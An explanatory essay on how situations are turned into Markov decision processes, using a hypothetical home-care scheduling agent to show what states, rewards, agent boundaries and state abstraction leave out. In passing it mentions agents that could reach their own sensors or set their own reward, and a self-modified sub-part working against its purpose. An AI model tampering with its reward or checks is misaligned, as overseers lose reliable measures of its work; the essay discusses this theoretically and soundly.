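# Modelling the world for AI decisions: what is lost when situations become states, observations and rewards

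## How a situation becomes a formal decision problem

A formal decision problem is a mathematical description of a choice, or a series of choices, that is exact enough for a computer to work on. It lists the possible conditions, the available actions, what each action leads to and how good each result is. Operations researchers use such descriptions to plan delivery routes and staff rotas. They are also the starting point for reinforcement learning, a family of artificial intelligence methods in which a program, called the agent, improves its choices by trying actions and receiving numerical scores. A person or an algorithm has to supply the description, and the agent then works from it rather than from the situation itself. If the description leaves out a difference, the agent cannot take it into account, however much it matters to the people involved.

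### States, actions, transitions and rewards

The usual form is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it as a tuple (S, A, T, R). S is the set of states, each a complete description, in the model's terms, of how things are at one moment. A is the set of actions. T is the transition function, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. R is the reward function, where R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, as a number, for taking a in s. The name "Markov" refers to the Markov property, which requires that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier states. Real situations often fail this condition unless the modeller chooses the states carefully.

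A hypothetical home-care agency has a scheduling agent that must fill 240 minutes of one care worker's time. A short visit takes 20 minutes and a long one takes 40, and either completes the client's listed tasks, such as medication and breakfast. The state consists of the client, the outstanding tasks and the minutes left. The two actions are a short visit and a long visit, and each completed visit earns a reward of 1. Travel takes no time, nothing goes wrong, and at least twelve clients are waiting. The agent can therefore score 12 with twelve short visits but only 6 with six long ones.

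A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, such as "always book a short visit". The value of a state under a policy is the expected total of the reward still to come. Most formulations discount that total, multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, gives two reasons to discount: it keeps the total finite when there is no last step, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 from fifteen steps away and 0.84 from seventeen. Discounting also amounts to assuming that the process has a 1 − γ chance of stopping after every step.

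The best value obtainable from each state, V*, satisfies Bellman's equation:

V*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′) ]

A state's value is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action may lead to. The home-care day is small enough to solve this way by hand. If γ is 1 and V(m) is the best score obtainable with m minutes left, then V(0) is 0, and each larger value is the greater of 1 + V(m − 20) and, if there is time for a long visit, 1 + V(m − 40). Working upwards gives V(m) = m/20. At the start of the day, a short visit leads to 1 + V(220) = 12 and a long one to 1 + V(200) = 11. A long visit therefore lowers the total by one point because it displaces a short visit, and nothing in the model offsets that loss. Short visits still score higher with discounting. At γ = 0.9 per visit, twelve short visits are worth about 7.2 and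 six long ones about 4.7.

Longer visits earn no extra reward even when there is time for them. If only eight clients are waiting, eight short visits followed by 80 idle minutes score 8, and so do four short visits and four long ones. I doubt many clients would rate the two days equally.

### When the agent cannot see the state

An MDP assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, drops this assumption. Kaelbling and colleagues add to the tuple a set of observations, Ω, and an observation function, O, where O(s′, a, o) is the probability of receiving observation o after action a has led to state s′. A policy that reacts only to the latest observation does badly, because it must do the same thing in every place that looks the same. The agent needs the full sequence of its past observations and actions, called its history, or some summary of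 it.

Their example is a corridor of four cells, with the goal in the third. The other three cells look identical. A move east or west works nine times in ten and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into an end wall leaves the agent where it was. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be in any of the three plain cells, moves east and does not find the goal. Its probabilities for the first, second and fourth cells become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still does not find the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Such a distribution is called a belief state and, if computed correctly, contains everything in the history that is relevant to where the agent is now. An agent can therefore treat belief states as the states of a new, fully visible MDP, but computing an exact solution is, in Murphy's phrase, "wildly intractable".

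A POMDP represents uncertainty about which of the listed states holds, so it can account for a hidden condition only if the modeller has listed it. In the home-care example, the modeller could add the client's distress to the state as a hidden yes-or-no variable and treat a note in the worker's log as an unreliable sign of it. The agent could then reason about the client's distress without observing it directly.

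The word "state" causes some of the confusion. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from the AI company World Labs, uses it for the underlying reality: every object, position and velocity. No agent inside the world ever sees this state directly. A modeller's state contains far less and is complete only within the model. Textbooks can also blur the distinction between states and observations. Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses the letter s for "a state or observation".

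### The choices a modeller makes

Someone has to make seven choices before any of these symbols means anything. The choices in the home-care example are crude, so it is useful to compare them with those in a serious model. Khorasanian, Patrick and Sauré (2024), in *Dynamic Home Care Routing and Scheduling with Uncertain Number of Visits*, built an MDP for a single nurse after working with a not-for-profit home-care provider in Canada.

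| Choice | The invented example | Khorasanian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent ends | At the scheduling program; the worker is part of the environment | At the provider's planning; the nurse's actual visits are part of the environment |
| What counts as a state | Client, tasks outstanding, minutes left | Numbers of patients by service type, area, visits completed and day of next visit, plus new referrals |
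| What the agent senses | The whole state | The whole state |
| Which actions exist | Short visit, long visit | Reject or book a referral, divert a visit to an on-call nurse, order the route, add overtime |
| How long a step lasts | One visit | One day |
| When an episode ends | At zero minutes | Never; later costs count for less |
| What earns reward | 1 per completed visit | Lower costs of rejection, diversion, overtime and travel, each with a weight |

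The Canadian model is much richer, but its state holds counts of patients, so two patients with the same service type, area, number of past visits and next visit day are interchangeable.

The length of a time step can affect what a model has to assume, and it changes what the discount factor γ means. Khorasanian and colleagues had decisions made once a day, so they had to assume that no referral needs a visit on the day it arrives. At γ = 0.95, an agent looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) = 20 steps ahead, which is two seconds if a step lasts a tenth of a second and nearly three weeks if it lasts a day.

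The end of the episode matters in a similar way. In the invented example, the episode ends with the day, so the agent's reward does not fall if a client who felt rushed cancels the next week. A model with no last day could at least account for the cancellation, provided that its states and transition probabilities represented it.

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 2,000 publications on training environments, divides the formal model into an environment and a task. The environment consists of the states, actions and transitions, and the task consists of the reward, starting conditions, discount factor and horizon. The same environment can then be used for any number of tasks. If the home-care agency gave 2 points for a long visit, every schedule that filled the day would score 12. If it gave 3, six long visits would score 18 and twelve short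 ones would score 12. The clients and their needs would be the same in all three versions.

### Written by hand or learned from data

Khorasanian and colleagues wrote their transition rules themselves. A program can instead learn from recorded experience to predict what follows from an action, and such a learned predictor is called a world model. The survey *World Models* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition of the term, and notes that people apply it even to video generators that don't model actions or rewards. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes hybrids of learned and hand-built parts, and judges a world model by the decisions it makes possible. In reinforcement learning the meaning is narrower, usually a learned transition model together with a predictor of reward.

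A newer method, between these two, has a language model write the world model as a program. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, the code runs the same way every time, and people can inspect, replay and verify it separately from the language model that wrote it. But the code can still be wrong about the world, as it was in *VisualPatchWorld* (2026), which tested programs on a simulated two-link arm whose state included both the joint angles and the fingertip's position. The baseline programs, written by three different language models, all moved the fingertip as if it were a free point, although the joints determine where it can be. The paper's own method, which also uses no human-written physics code, raised the score on this kind of arm task from 88.5% to 98.9%, and on a block-pushing task from 12.8% to 92.3%.

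Those large gains concern the transition function. Learning can also find a compact encoding of the state, but it cannot recover information that was never recorded. A predictor trained on visit logs that contain only arrival times, departure times and ticked boxes may forecast durations very well and still contain no information about whether anyone in the house had a conversation.

### Three kinds of loss

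The home-care model leaves out things such as conversation, the client's mood and a promise the worker made yesterday to stay and read through a hospital letter. Care standards treat some of these as central. In *Quality statement 4*, NICE, which issues health and care guidance in England, asks for visits to older people to last at least 30 minutes, because shorter ones risk being rushed and compromising dignity. It allows exceptions by prior agreement if the worker is known to the person, the visit is part of a wider package of support and there is enough time for the specific task or check. Of these conditions, only the time for the task has a counterpart in the model. One of NICE's suggested measures is the share of visits that last at least 30 minutes. The twelve-visit day scores 0% and the six-visit day 100%, the reverse of the agent's ranking.

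Much of what is lost could have been included in the model. Representing promises to clients, for example, takes only one yes-or-no entry per client and a reward for keeping the promise. Researchers often repair such omissions. Khorasanian and colleagues point out that an earlier model by Cire and Diamant fixed every visit at 45 minutes and placed a patient's visits on consecutive days. Their own model allows different durations and patterns for different services. *NurseSchedRL* (2025), a system for assigning nurses to patients, includes skill matching, fairness and continuity of care in the reward. A continuity term can count how often the same nurse returns, but it does not measure whether the patient trusts her, which might require another variable.

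A limit of expression is more serious, because the loss comes from the formalism itself and no added variable, action or reward term would fix it. Researchers disagree about whether such limits exist, and where. One candidate is a goal for which no sum of rewards ranks the outcomes correctly. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that all goals can be thought of as maximising expected cumulative reward, rules out such goals. Another candidate is an event that nobody thought of when listing the states.

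Using a model can also make it inaccurate, even if it was accurate when it went live. Once the agency schedules by completed visits, coordinators may trim task lists to fit 20 minutes, and clients may stop raising anything that takes longer. The old records then no longer match the service. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, report a related difficulty with health programs that decide when to send people prompts on their phones. Poorly delivered prompts can lead a person to delete the app, which ends both the help and the data collection. Populations also change between deployments for reasons unconnected with the program. HeartSteps, which sends walking suggestions, went first to sedentary adults, then to adults with high blood pressure and later to adults with obesity.

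### Why anyone accepts the losses

A situation has to be simplified before anything can be computed from it. Gazi and colleagues note that a modeller can always satisfy the Markov property by making the state the entire history, but that such a state may be prohibitively large. Even in the toy example, twelve clients, each served or not, and thirteen possible values for the minutes left allow up to 2¹² × 13 = 53,248 combinations. Adding one more yes-or-no fact about each client, such as an outstanding promise, multiplies that by 4,096, to about 218 million. Two further facts about each client take it past three quadrillion. Some methods avoid going through every combination, but they approximate, which is also a simplification.

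A detailed model also predicts less well, because it has more quantities to estimate and a program that interacts with each person a few times a day has little data to estimate them from. Gazi and colleagues describe designers who deliberately drop weaker features, pool data across people or shorten the agent's horizon, accepting some systematic error to get steadier early decisions. That can be the better choice for a new patient, since an erratic program does its harm in the first weeks.

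People can also check an explicit model. Khorasanian and colleagues could not solve their MDP exactly, so they approximated it. In numerical experiments, the resulting policy outperformed a short-sighted rule that reflects current practice. The comparison covers rejections, diversions, overtime and travel. A manager can see those four outcomes, argue about their weights and rerun the experiment, which is harder to do with the unwritten habits of whoever draws up the rota now.

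## The line between agent and environment

Before anyone can list states or actions, they have to decide which part of the situation makes the choices. In the home-care example, it seemed obvious that the scheduling program chooses and everything else responds. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning (2018), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. The line marks the limit of the agent's control, so an agent may know exactly how something works and still have to treat it as part of the environment.

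By this rule most of a robot is environment. The program can send a voltage to a motor, but it cannot decree where the arm ends up. The reward goes outside too, even if a chip in the robot's own casing computes it, because the reward defines the task and an agent that could set it at will would have no task left. (Some agents can in fact reach their own sensors or scores, a problem that belongs with observation.)

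### Several places to draw it

Sutton and Barto ask readers where a driver's actions begin. The actions could be movements of the pedals and wheel, the torque on the tyres, twitches of the driver's muscles, or choices of where to go. The chapter leaves readers to decide, as an exercise, whether there is a fundamental reason to prefer one or the choice is free. The home-care agency's actions could be defined at a similar range of levels.

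| Line drawn around | What the agent chooses | The care worker is | What a point per completed visit then encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scheduling program | Short or long visits | Environment | Booking as many visits as she is likely to finish |
| The program and the worker | Also what happens in each home | Part of the agent | Getting through the tasks fast |
| The whole agency | Also whom to hire and what goes on each task list | Part of the agent | Writing short task lists |
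| The worker alone | How long to stay and what to do | The agent | Ticking boxes |

The reward is the same in every row, but the goal changes. It changes most when the line is drawn around the whole agency, because the agent then includes the coordinators who write the task lists. They can make a visit "complete" by asking for less, which comes close to letting the agent set its own reward.

If the agent is the program alone, Sutton and Barto's rule puts the worker in the environment, because the program can book 20 minutes but cannot make her leave. The toy model instead treated her as an actuator, a device that carries out commands, by assuming that every visit takes exactly as long as booked. If one short visit in ten runs to 40 minutes, the average rises to 22 minutes, and nearly eleven visits fit into the day instead of twelve.

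That figure is right only while her habits stay the same. If she notices that the program always books twenty minutes, and starts staying for forty in half the homes, the average rises to 30 minutes and eight visits fit. The odds now depend on what the program did in earlier weeks. A modeller can add that history to the state or model her as a second agent with her own aims. The second option is harder, and is part of the larger problem of representing other minds. From her point of view, the bookings are observations, the visits are actions and the program is the environment.

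This reversal is mathematically exact. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) starts with a finite set of actions, A, and a finite set of observations, O, each with at least two members. An agent is a function from histories that end in an observation to probabilities over A. An environment is a function from histories that end in an action to probabilities over O. Swapping the two sets therefore turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

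The paper also defines a measure of influence in each direction. An agent's empowerment is how far its actions can affect what it later observes, and its plasticity is how far its observations can affect what it does. The agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. How far the worker's logs can influence the bookings is therefore a single quantity, whether it is described as the program's plasticity or the worker's empowerment. These definitions do not involve goals and apply equally to both sides. The modeller distinguishes agent from environment, usually by deciding whose rewards to add up.

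The line may also move while the agent is in use. *The Agent-Environment Boundary* (Gupta, 2024) suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding of its surroundings.

### What a clean line takes for granted

Standard models assume that a line separates the agent from its environment and that signals cross it only through the listed actions and observations. They also assume that the agent is not made of the environment's parts, so nothing in the environment can alter it, and that it has room for a model of everything it may need to predict, however large. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey of where these assumptions fail, illustrates the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, where he sees only the screen, touches only the controller and never has to think about himself.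 Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve.

The purest Alexei in the literature is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, and predicts with a weighted mixture of them all:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σᵢ wᵢ νᵢ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

Here a₁…aₜ are the actions so far and e₁…eₜ are the percepts, each consisting of an observation and a reward. Each νᵢ is a candidate environment, which gives the probability of those percepts if the agent takes those actions. Its starting weight, wᵢ, is higher for simpler environments. Candidates that predict badly lose influence as evidence comes in. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the mixture, assuming it will choose its later actions the same way.

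AIXI's list of candidate environments omits any world that contains AIXI, because every candidate is computable and AIXI is not. Smaller agents have a similar problem, since a fully detailed model of a world that includes the agent must include a fully detailed model of the agent. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Even when the true environment is not on the list, the mixture's total prediction loss exceeds that of any listed candidate i by at most log(1/wᵢ). But the agent's beliefs may swing back and forth for ever, its probabilities may not match real frequencies, and it may get causes wrong. The existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume that the true environment is on the list.

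AIXI's reasoning also takes place outside the world it models, so nothing in that world can interrupt or edit it. The home-care program, however, runs on a server. Its managers can switch it off after enough complaints, and the vendor can replace it overnight, but its model has no transition to a day when a different program does the booking. Emmy can also rebuild herself, so she must judge whether the improved version will keep her goals. If she sets up a part of herself to earn money, for example, that part may work against the purpose the money was for.

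The line between agent and environment also fails for choice. Alexei's game is a function from button presses to pictures, so he can compare what different presses would do. Emmy's choice is a fact about the world, and she may already know it if she knows herself well enough. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that knows its own program, cares only about money, and must take either $5 or $10. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, takes the $5 if it can prove that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10.

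Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". If S had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. S would then be true. Its first half would hold because the agent gets $5, and its second half because logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. So the agent can prove that if S has a proof, S is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, anyone who can prove this about a sentence can prove the sentence itself. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

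No one expects a real robot to lose $5 this way, and people make the choice easily, but the example shows that "what would happen if I did otherwise" has no agreed formal meaning for an agent that models itself. Making the agent occasionally act at random gives it some evidence about its other options, but that evidence is sometimes misleading. For example, an aspiring security guard who steals once, unpredictably, might get away with it, but one who steals as a matter of policy won't get the job if the interviewer is a good enough judge of character.

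Wyeth and Hutter (2025) have since tried the most direct repair, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by using one universal predictor for both actions and percepts, so that it also has to predict the agent's own behaviour. In a trivial environment where each percept copies the action just taken, an adversary can choose a sequence of actions on which the predictor never converges to the correct prediction. It is an open question whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities to sum to one fixes the failure for deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter prefer an older approach based on reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. This approach treats agent and environment alike, but the resulting agent still needs unlimited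 computing power.

### Whether the agent is in the world or in the description

If the line can go in several places, there may be no fact about where the agent ends. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on a reference frame, a set of commitments that the observer brings. They adopt a definition of agency with four conditions and argue that each requires a separate commitment.

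An agent must be an individual with a boundary, but that boundary can be drawn in different places. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick that a person uses to feel the way may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. An agent must also be the source of its own actions, as a bird is when it flaps its wings and a wall is not when a wrecking ball knocks it down. A formal test for this gives different answers depending on which causal variables are chosen. In the home-care case, the bookings trace back to the manager if the diagram includes the manager's order to maximise visits, and only to the program if it omits the order.

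An agent must also have a goal, but every system's behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees behaves as if it aimed at 20 degrees, and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. Observers need a principle, such as simplicity or usefulness, to decide which goals are meaningful. Finally, an agent must adapt. A fixed table that pairs each state with an action adapts if any change of output with input counts as adapting, but not if adapting means changing the table. The paper concludes that because agency requires all four conditions, any judgement of agency is relative to the frame.

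Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. The argument establishes that a verdict needs a frame, but it doesn't automatically follow that the verdict varies from one reasonable frame to another. A rock, for example, might fail at least one condition in every frame that anybody has a use for. They also call the choices arbitrary, which is hard to reconcile with their interest in principles for choosing among frames. One reason to prefer a frame is that it helps predict what a system will do next.

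*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024), an earlier paper with the same lead author, argues that the field has hardly studied the agent's side. It has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP, but no standard model of an agent. Any particular learning algorithm is one way an agent might work, not a general account of what agents are. The paper connects this "environment spotlight" with researchers' difficulty in studying embeddedness, bodies and limited resources. Its other two dogmas are treating learning as a search that ends once the agent has solved the task, and the reward hypothesis, which needs separate discussion.

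The neglect has been convenient because leaving the agent unspecified lets researchers run any two programs on the same MDP and compare their scores. The bare function from histories to actions is general enough to serve as an agent model, but it has no memory limit and no physical parts, so most of Emmy's problems cannot arise in it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) proposes starting from biology instead and grounding agency in the thermodynamics of living things.

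### A world bigger than the agent

Limited memory is the part of embeddedness that working engineers run into first. Khurram Javed's big world hypothesis, which he later developed with Sutton, addresses this limit. According to a summary of his 2023 talk published by Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, it holds that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which could not represent the best policy even with infinite data. Javed concludes that algorithms that need little computation and never stop learning are a promising approach. For example, a small scheduling program might do better by fitting this month's clients and forgetting last year's than by looking for one rule that suits everybody.

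Researchers usually impose this limit in experiments by capping the agent's memory or computing power, and the cap can look arbitrary. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the limit from the agent being part of its environment. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The Game of Life can run any computer program, including an agent. The agent is then a finite patch of cells that hold its input, output and memory, and the grid's ordinary rules carry out its computation. To the agent, the rest of the grid is a POMDP with infinitely many states. Because the patch is finite, there are always patterns of behaviour it cannot produce, however large it is.

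The paper also proves that an agent in this position is suboptimal if it stops learning, but this depends on what it is trying to do. The objective is a quantity called interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

K is the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence. In the second term, the program also receives the past as input. Constant behaviour scores low because both terms are small, and coin-flipping scores low because knowing the past doesn't shorten the program. In practice, Lewandowski and colleagues replace K with prediction error, and subtract the error of a predictor that keeps learning from the error of a frozen copy. A predictor that stops learning then scores zero by definition, so the theorem comes close to restating the objective. Interactivity is also of no use to a care agency in itself. The paper's experiment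 is more informative than the theorem. Agents that observed only their own actions had to keep the score up. Standard nonlinear networks collapsed, while deep linear networks sustained the score and did better with more layers.

### Three things a world model can be a model of

An agent may not need to model the whole world. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan et al., 2026) separates three prediction tasks that the phrase "world model" conflates. A model of the environment predicts observations given any actions. A model of the agent predicts actions given any observations. A joint model predicts the stream of actions and observations that this particular agent and environment produce together. For each task, the paper groups histories that lead to identical predictions, and each group is one state of the smallest adequate model. The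 groupings generally differ across the three tasks.

Their example is a hidden switch that is either 0 or 1. One action resets it by a fair coin toss, the other holds it steady, and after each action the agent gets a noisy reading. If readings are right nine times in ten, one reading after a reset makes the indicated value 90% likely, two matching readings make it 98.8% likely, and three make it 99.9% likely. The agent can keep holding indefinitely, and each extra matching reading changes the forecast slightly, so a full model of the environment needs infinitely many states.

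If the switch is connected to a simple controller that resets, holds once or twice and then resets again, long runs of holding never happen. Although the switch itself is unchanged, the joint model now needs only five states. A model of the environment restricted to the actions the controller takes also needs five, plus one extra state for situations that never come up.

This helps small agents in big worlds, but their models can leave out actions they have never taken. A model learned from the records of an agency that has only ever booked twenty-minute visits can be compact and accurate, yet contain no information about hour-long ones. The mathematical model maps any question about them to its extra state. An ordinary neural network would return a number without indicating that it had no data on such visits. For interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, Baltieri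 and colleagues conclude that a compact internal representation may describe the agent and its world together rather than how the world would respond to a different agent.

### When a wrong line does no harm

An engineer could accept nearly all of this and change nothing, since every model is wrong somewhere and a chess program plays no worse for ignoring the physics of its processor. Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) gives this view some mathematical support. Programs that learn Atari games often shrink the screen image before processing it. A designer can count this step as part of the agent or part of the environment, and the theoretically optimal values depend on that choice. But once the designer has fixed how the program represents its estimates, many learning algorithms do exactly the same thing either way.

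Guarantees about the program are less robust to moving the line. Jiang describes a problem with two equally likely situations and only one available action, which gives a reward of 1 in one situation and 0 in the other. The program estimates 0.5 for both. If the line makes the situations indistinguishable, this estimate is correct, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.5. If the line leaves them distinct, the estimate is off by 0.5 each time. The mean squared error is then 0.25, and the robust version of the same theorem guarantees only 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5. The program and the rewards it receives are the same in both cases, so anyone using such a guarantee as evidence of safety needs to know where the line was drawn.

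The line between agent and environment does practical harm when the environment contains other learners, especially copies of the agent. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out that standard methods treat the environment as stationary, even though it changes as others in it learn and form expectations about the agent. Suppose two care agencies run the same scheduling program, and each copy can offer bonuses to lure the other's staff. If neither offers bonuses, each agency earns 10. If both do, each earns 6. If only one does, it earns 12 and the other earns 4. A program that treats its rival as a fixed part of the environment will offer bonuses, because doing so earns its agency 2 more whatever the rival does. Since both agencies run that program, both offer bonuses and each earns 6.

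But the rival is the same program in the same position, so it will almost certainly do the same. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues design predict their own actions along with everything else, so they can treat their own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. They would compare 10 with 6 and hold back. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this is rational, since one copy's choice does not *cause* the other's. In classical game theory, the rational choice is to offer the bonus. The care workers might also prefer that, because a truce would hold down their pay.

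## State: which differences the model keeps

After separating the agent from its environment, the modeller has to choose which facts about the situation to include in the state. The agent cannot tell apart two situations that agree on all of those facts.

The usual test of whether a state contains enough is the Markov property: earlier states and actions add nothing to a forecast made from the present ones. Formally, for every possible past,

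P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …, s₀, a₀) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The reward has to meet the same condition. If both conditions hold, some policy that depends only on the present state does as well as any other, so the agent gains nothing by remembering the past.

The condition, however, concerns only how a state relates to earlier states, not how it relates to the world. The home-care model meets it because the outstanding tasks, the minutes left and the length of the visit determine the next state exactly. The equation doesn't include promises or conversations, so they can't make it false.

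### Two clients in one state

The home-care state has so far included the client's identity. Larger models, such as the Canadian nurse model, often leave it out to keep the number of states down. Suppose the agency does the same, so that the model records only the type of client, outstanding tasks and minutes left, and that Ada and Ben match on all three. Yesterday the worker promised Ada a long visit so that they could read through a hospital letter together, but she made no promise to Ben.

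This is called aliasing, where situations that call for different actions look the same in the model. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, defines a policy π as Markovian if π(h) = π(h′) whenever the histories h and h′ end in the same state. Ada's history contains a promise and Ben's doesn't, but both end in the same state, so a Markovian policy must treat them alike. If it books long visits, Ben gets twenty minutes he didn't need, and if it books short ones, the worker breaks her promise. A policy that books a long visit with probability p still gets only one of the two bookings right on average, whatever p is, and gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most a quarter. More training doesn't help, because no policy over these states does better.

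An agent also has to treat different situations alike to learn anything general. Wernsdorfer and Schmid (2014), in *Grounding Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Models for Knowledge Transfer*, describe an agent that learns to walk down a short corridor and then has to walk down a longer one. If its state is its coordinates, it has to learn again for the extra stretch, where every state is new. If the state is instead what lies in the four cells around it, the extra stretch looks like the old one and the agent carries on as before. But places where it should act differently may then look identical too. Wernsdorfer and Schmid also point out that whoever supplies a good list of states has already supplied a lot of knowledge about how to do the task.

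### Keeping the whole history

Defining the state as the entire history always restores the Markov property, as Gazi and colleagues noted, because the present state then contains the whole past, and the next state only adds the latest action and observation.

Using the full history as the state is impractical. With two actions and ten possible observations, each visit can go 20 ways, so twelve visits can go 20¹² ways, or about four quadrillion. An agent that treated each history as a separate state would almost never get a second attempt in the same state, and no computer could work through them all. Practical systems therefore keep a summary, which for Ada need only include the yes-or-no entry for a promise.

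A history also contains only what somebody recorded. If the worker made her promise at the door and never logged it, Ada and Ben have the same history, and the agent still can't tell them apart even though the Markov property holds.

### What merging does to a model

Researchers call a rule for merging states a state abstraction. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it as a function φ that assigns each detailed state s to an abstract state φ(s). In its example, an agent has to reach the far end of a wide, empty hallway. Only the distance to that end matters, so φ can merge all the cells in each row. This reduces a grid N cells wide and M cells long from N × M states to M.

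To plan with merged states, the modeller also needs weights that say how much each detailed state counts within its group. The merged model's rewards and transition probabilities are then weighted averages, and the averaging can break the Markov property even if the original model had it. Suppose the home-care agency merges "40 minutes left" and "20 minutes left" into "under an hour", with equal weights. A short visit from 40 minutes leaves 20, and a short visit from 20 ends the day, so in the merged model every short visit has a 50% chance of ending the day. A worker with 40 minutes left will make exactly two more short visits. The merged model gives an average of two, but also a one-in-four chance of three or more, which is impossible. The Markov property fails because the past now matters. An agent that remembered making one short visit since the clock fell below an hour would know that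 the next was the last.

Such a model is wrong, but it may still lead to good decisions. What an agency needs to know is which merges are safe.

### The ladder of abstractions

In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman put the known rules for merging states in order. Walsh, Li and Littman restate the results in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The results depend on Qᵖ(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following policy p afterwards. Q* is the same quantity when the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates Q* by adjusting a running guess after every step.

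| Merged states must share | Is the best plan in the merged model best in the full one? | Does Q-learning find a best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| For every action, the reward and the odds of moving into each merged group | Yes | Yes |
| Qᵖ for every action and every policy | Yes | Yes |
| Q* for every action | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though its estimates may never settle unless the agent explores by a fixed policy |
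| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

Any merge that satisfies one row also satisfies every row below it. Moving down the table therefore allows smaller models, which preserve less.

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the lower rows with a grid in which the agent can also change a colour setting, for a penalty that depends on the present colour. Changing the colour never helps. A rule that preserves Q* for every action must still keep track of colour, because colour determines the penalty. A rule that preserves only the best action and its value can drop colour. The rule that preserves only the best action also drops one of the agent's two coordinates, and ordinary planning then produces a worse policy.

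Merging states that share a best action can still lead planning to the wrong choice. Suppose the care worker can spend the afternoon in the north of town, where her visits will earn 10, or in the south, where they will earn 4 and she gets 1 extra for the shorter journey. Short visits are best in both places, so the rule merges north and south. In the merged model both journeys lead to the same state, so the extra point decides between them, and she goes south for 5 instead of north for 10. The best policy still exists in the merged model, as "go north, then book short visits". Planning misses it because planning compares values, and the merge has averaged those of north and south. A method that tries out whole policies and compares their results might still find it.

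Exact matches are rare in practice, so designers merge states that nearly match. Errors can then build up over many steps. For states whose Q* values differ by at most ε, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* lists a worst-case loss of 2εR/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 20, when the highest possible total reward is 100. This is a weak guarantee, though real losses may be far smaller.

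Nobody can check most of these rows without first solving the full problem, which the modeller hoped to avoid. Finding the smallest safe abstraction is also NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Walsh and colleagues suggest solving a few sample problems in full, keeping every variable that mattered in any of them, and using those variables for later problems of the same family. They note that this can fail if there are few samples or the new problem is rare.

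### Lossless for one reward, lossy for another

Every row of the table, including the strictest, depends on the reward, because in an MDP the reward determines which differences matter. Without it, a modeller could satisfy the strictest row's remaining condition by merging all the states into one, since every action would then lead from that state back to itself with certainty.

So an abstraction that loses nothing under one reward can lose a great deal under another. Suppose half the agency's clients are lonely. Under the original reward of 1 per completed visit, visits to lonely clients earn the same reward and take the same time as visits to other clients, so the modeller can merge the two groups even under the strictest rule. After complaints, the agency decides to reward visits by their value to the client. Ignoring the time visits take, a long visit is worth 3 to a lonely client and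 1 to anyone else, and a short visit is worth 2 to everyone.

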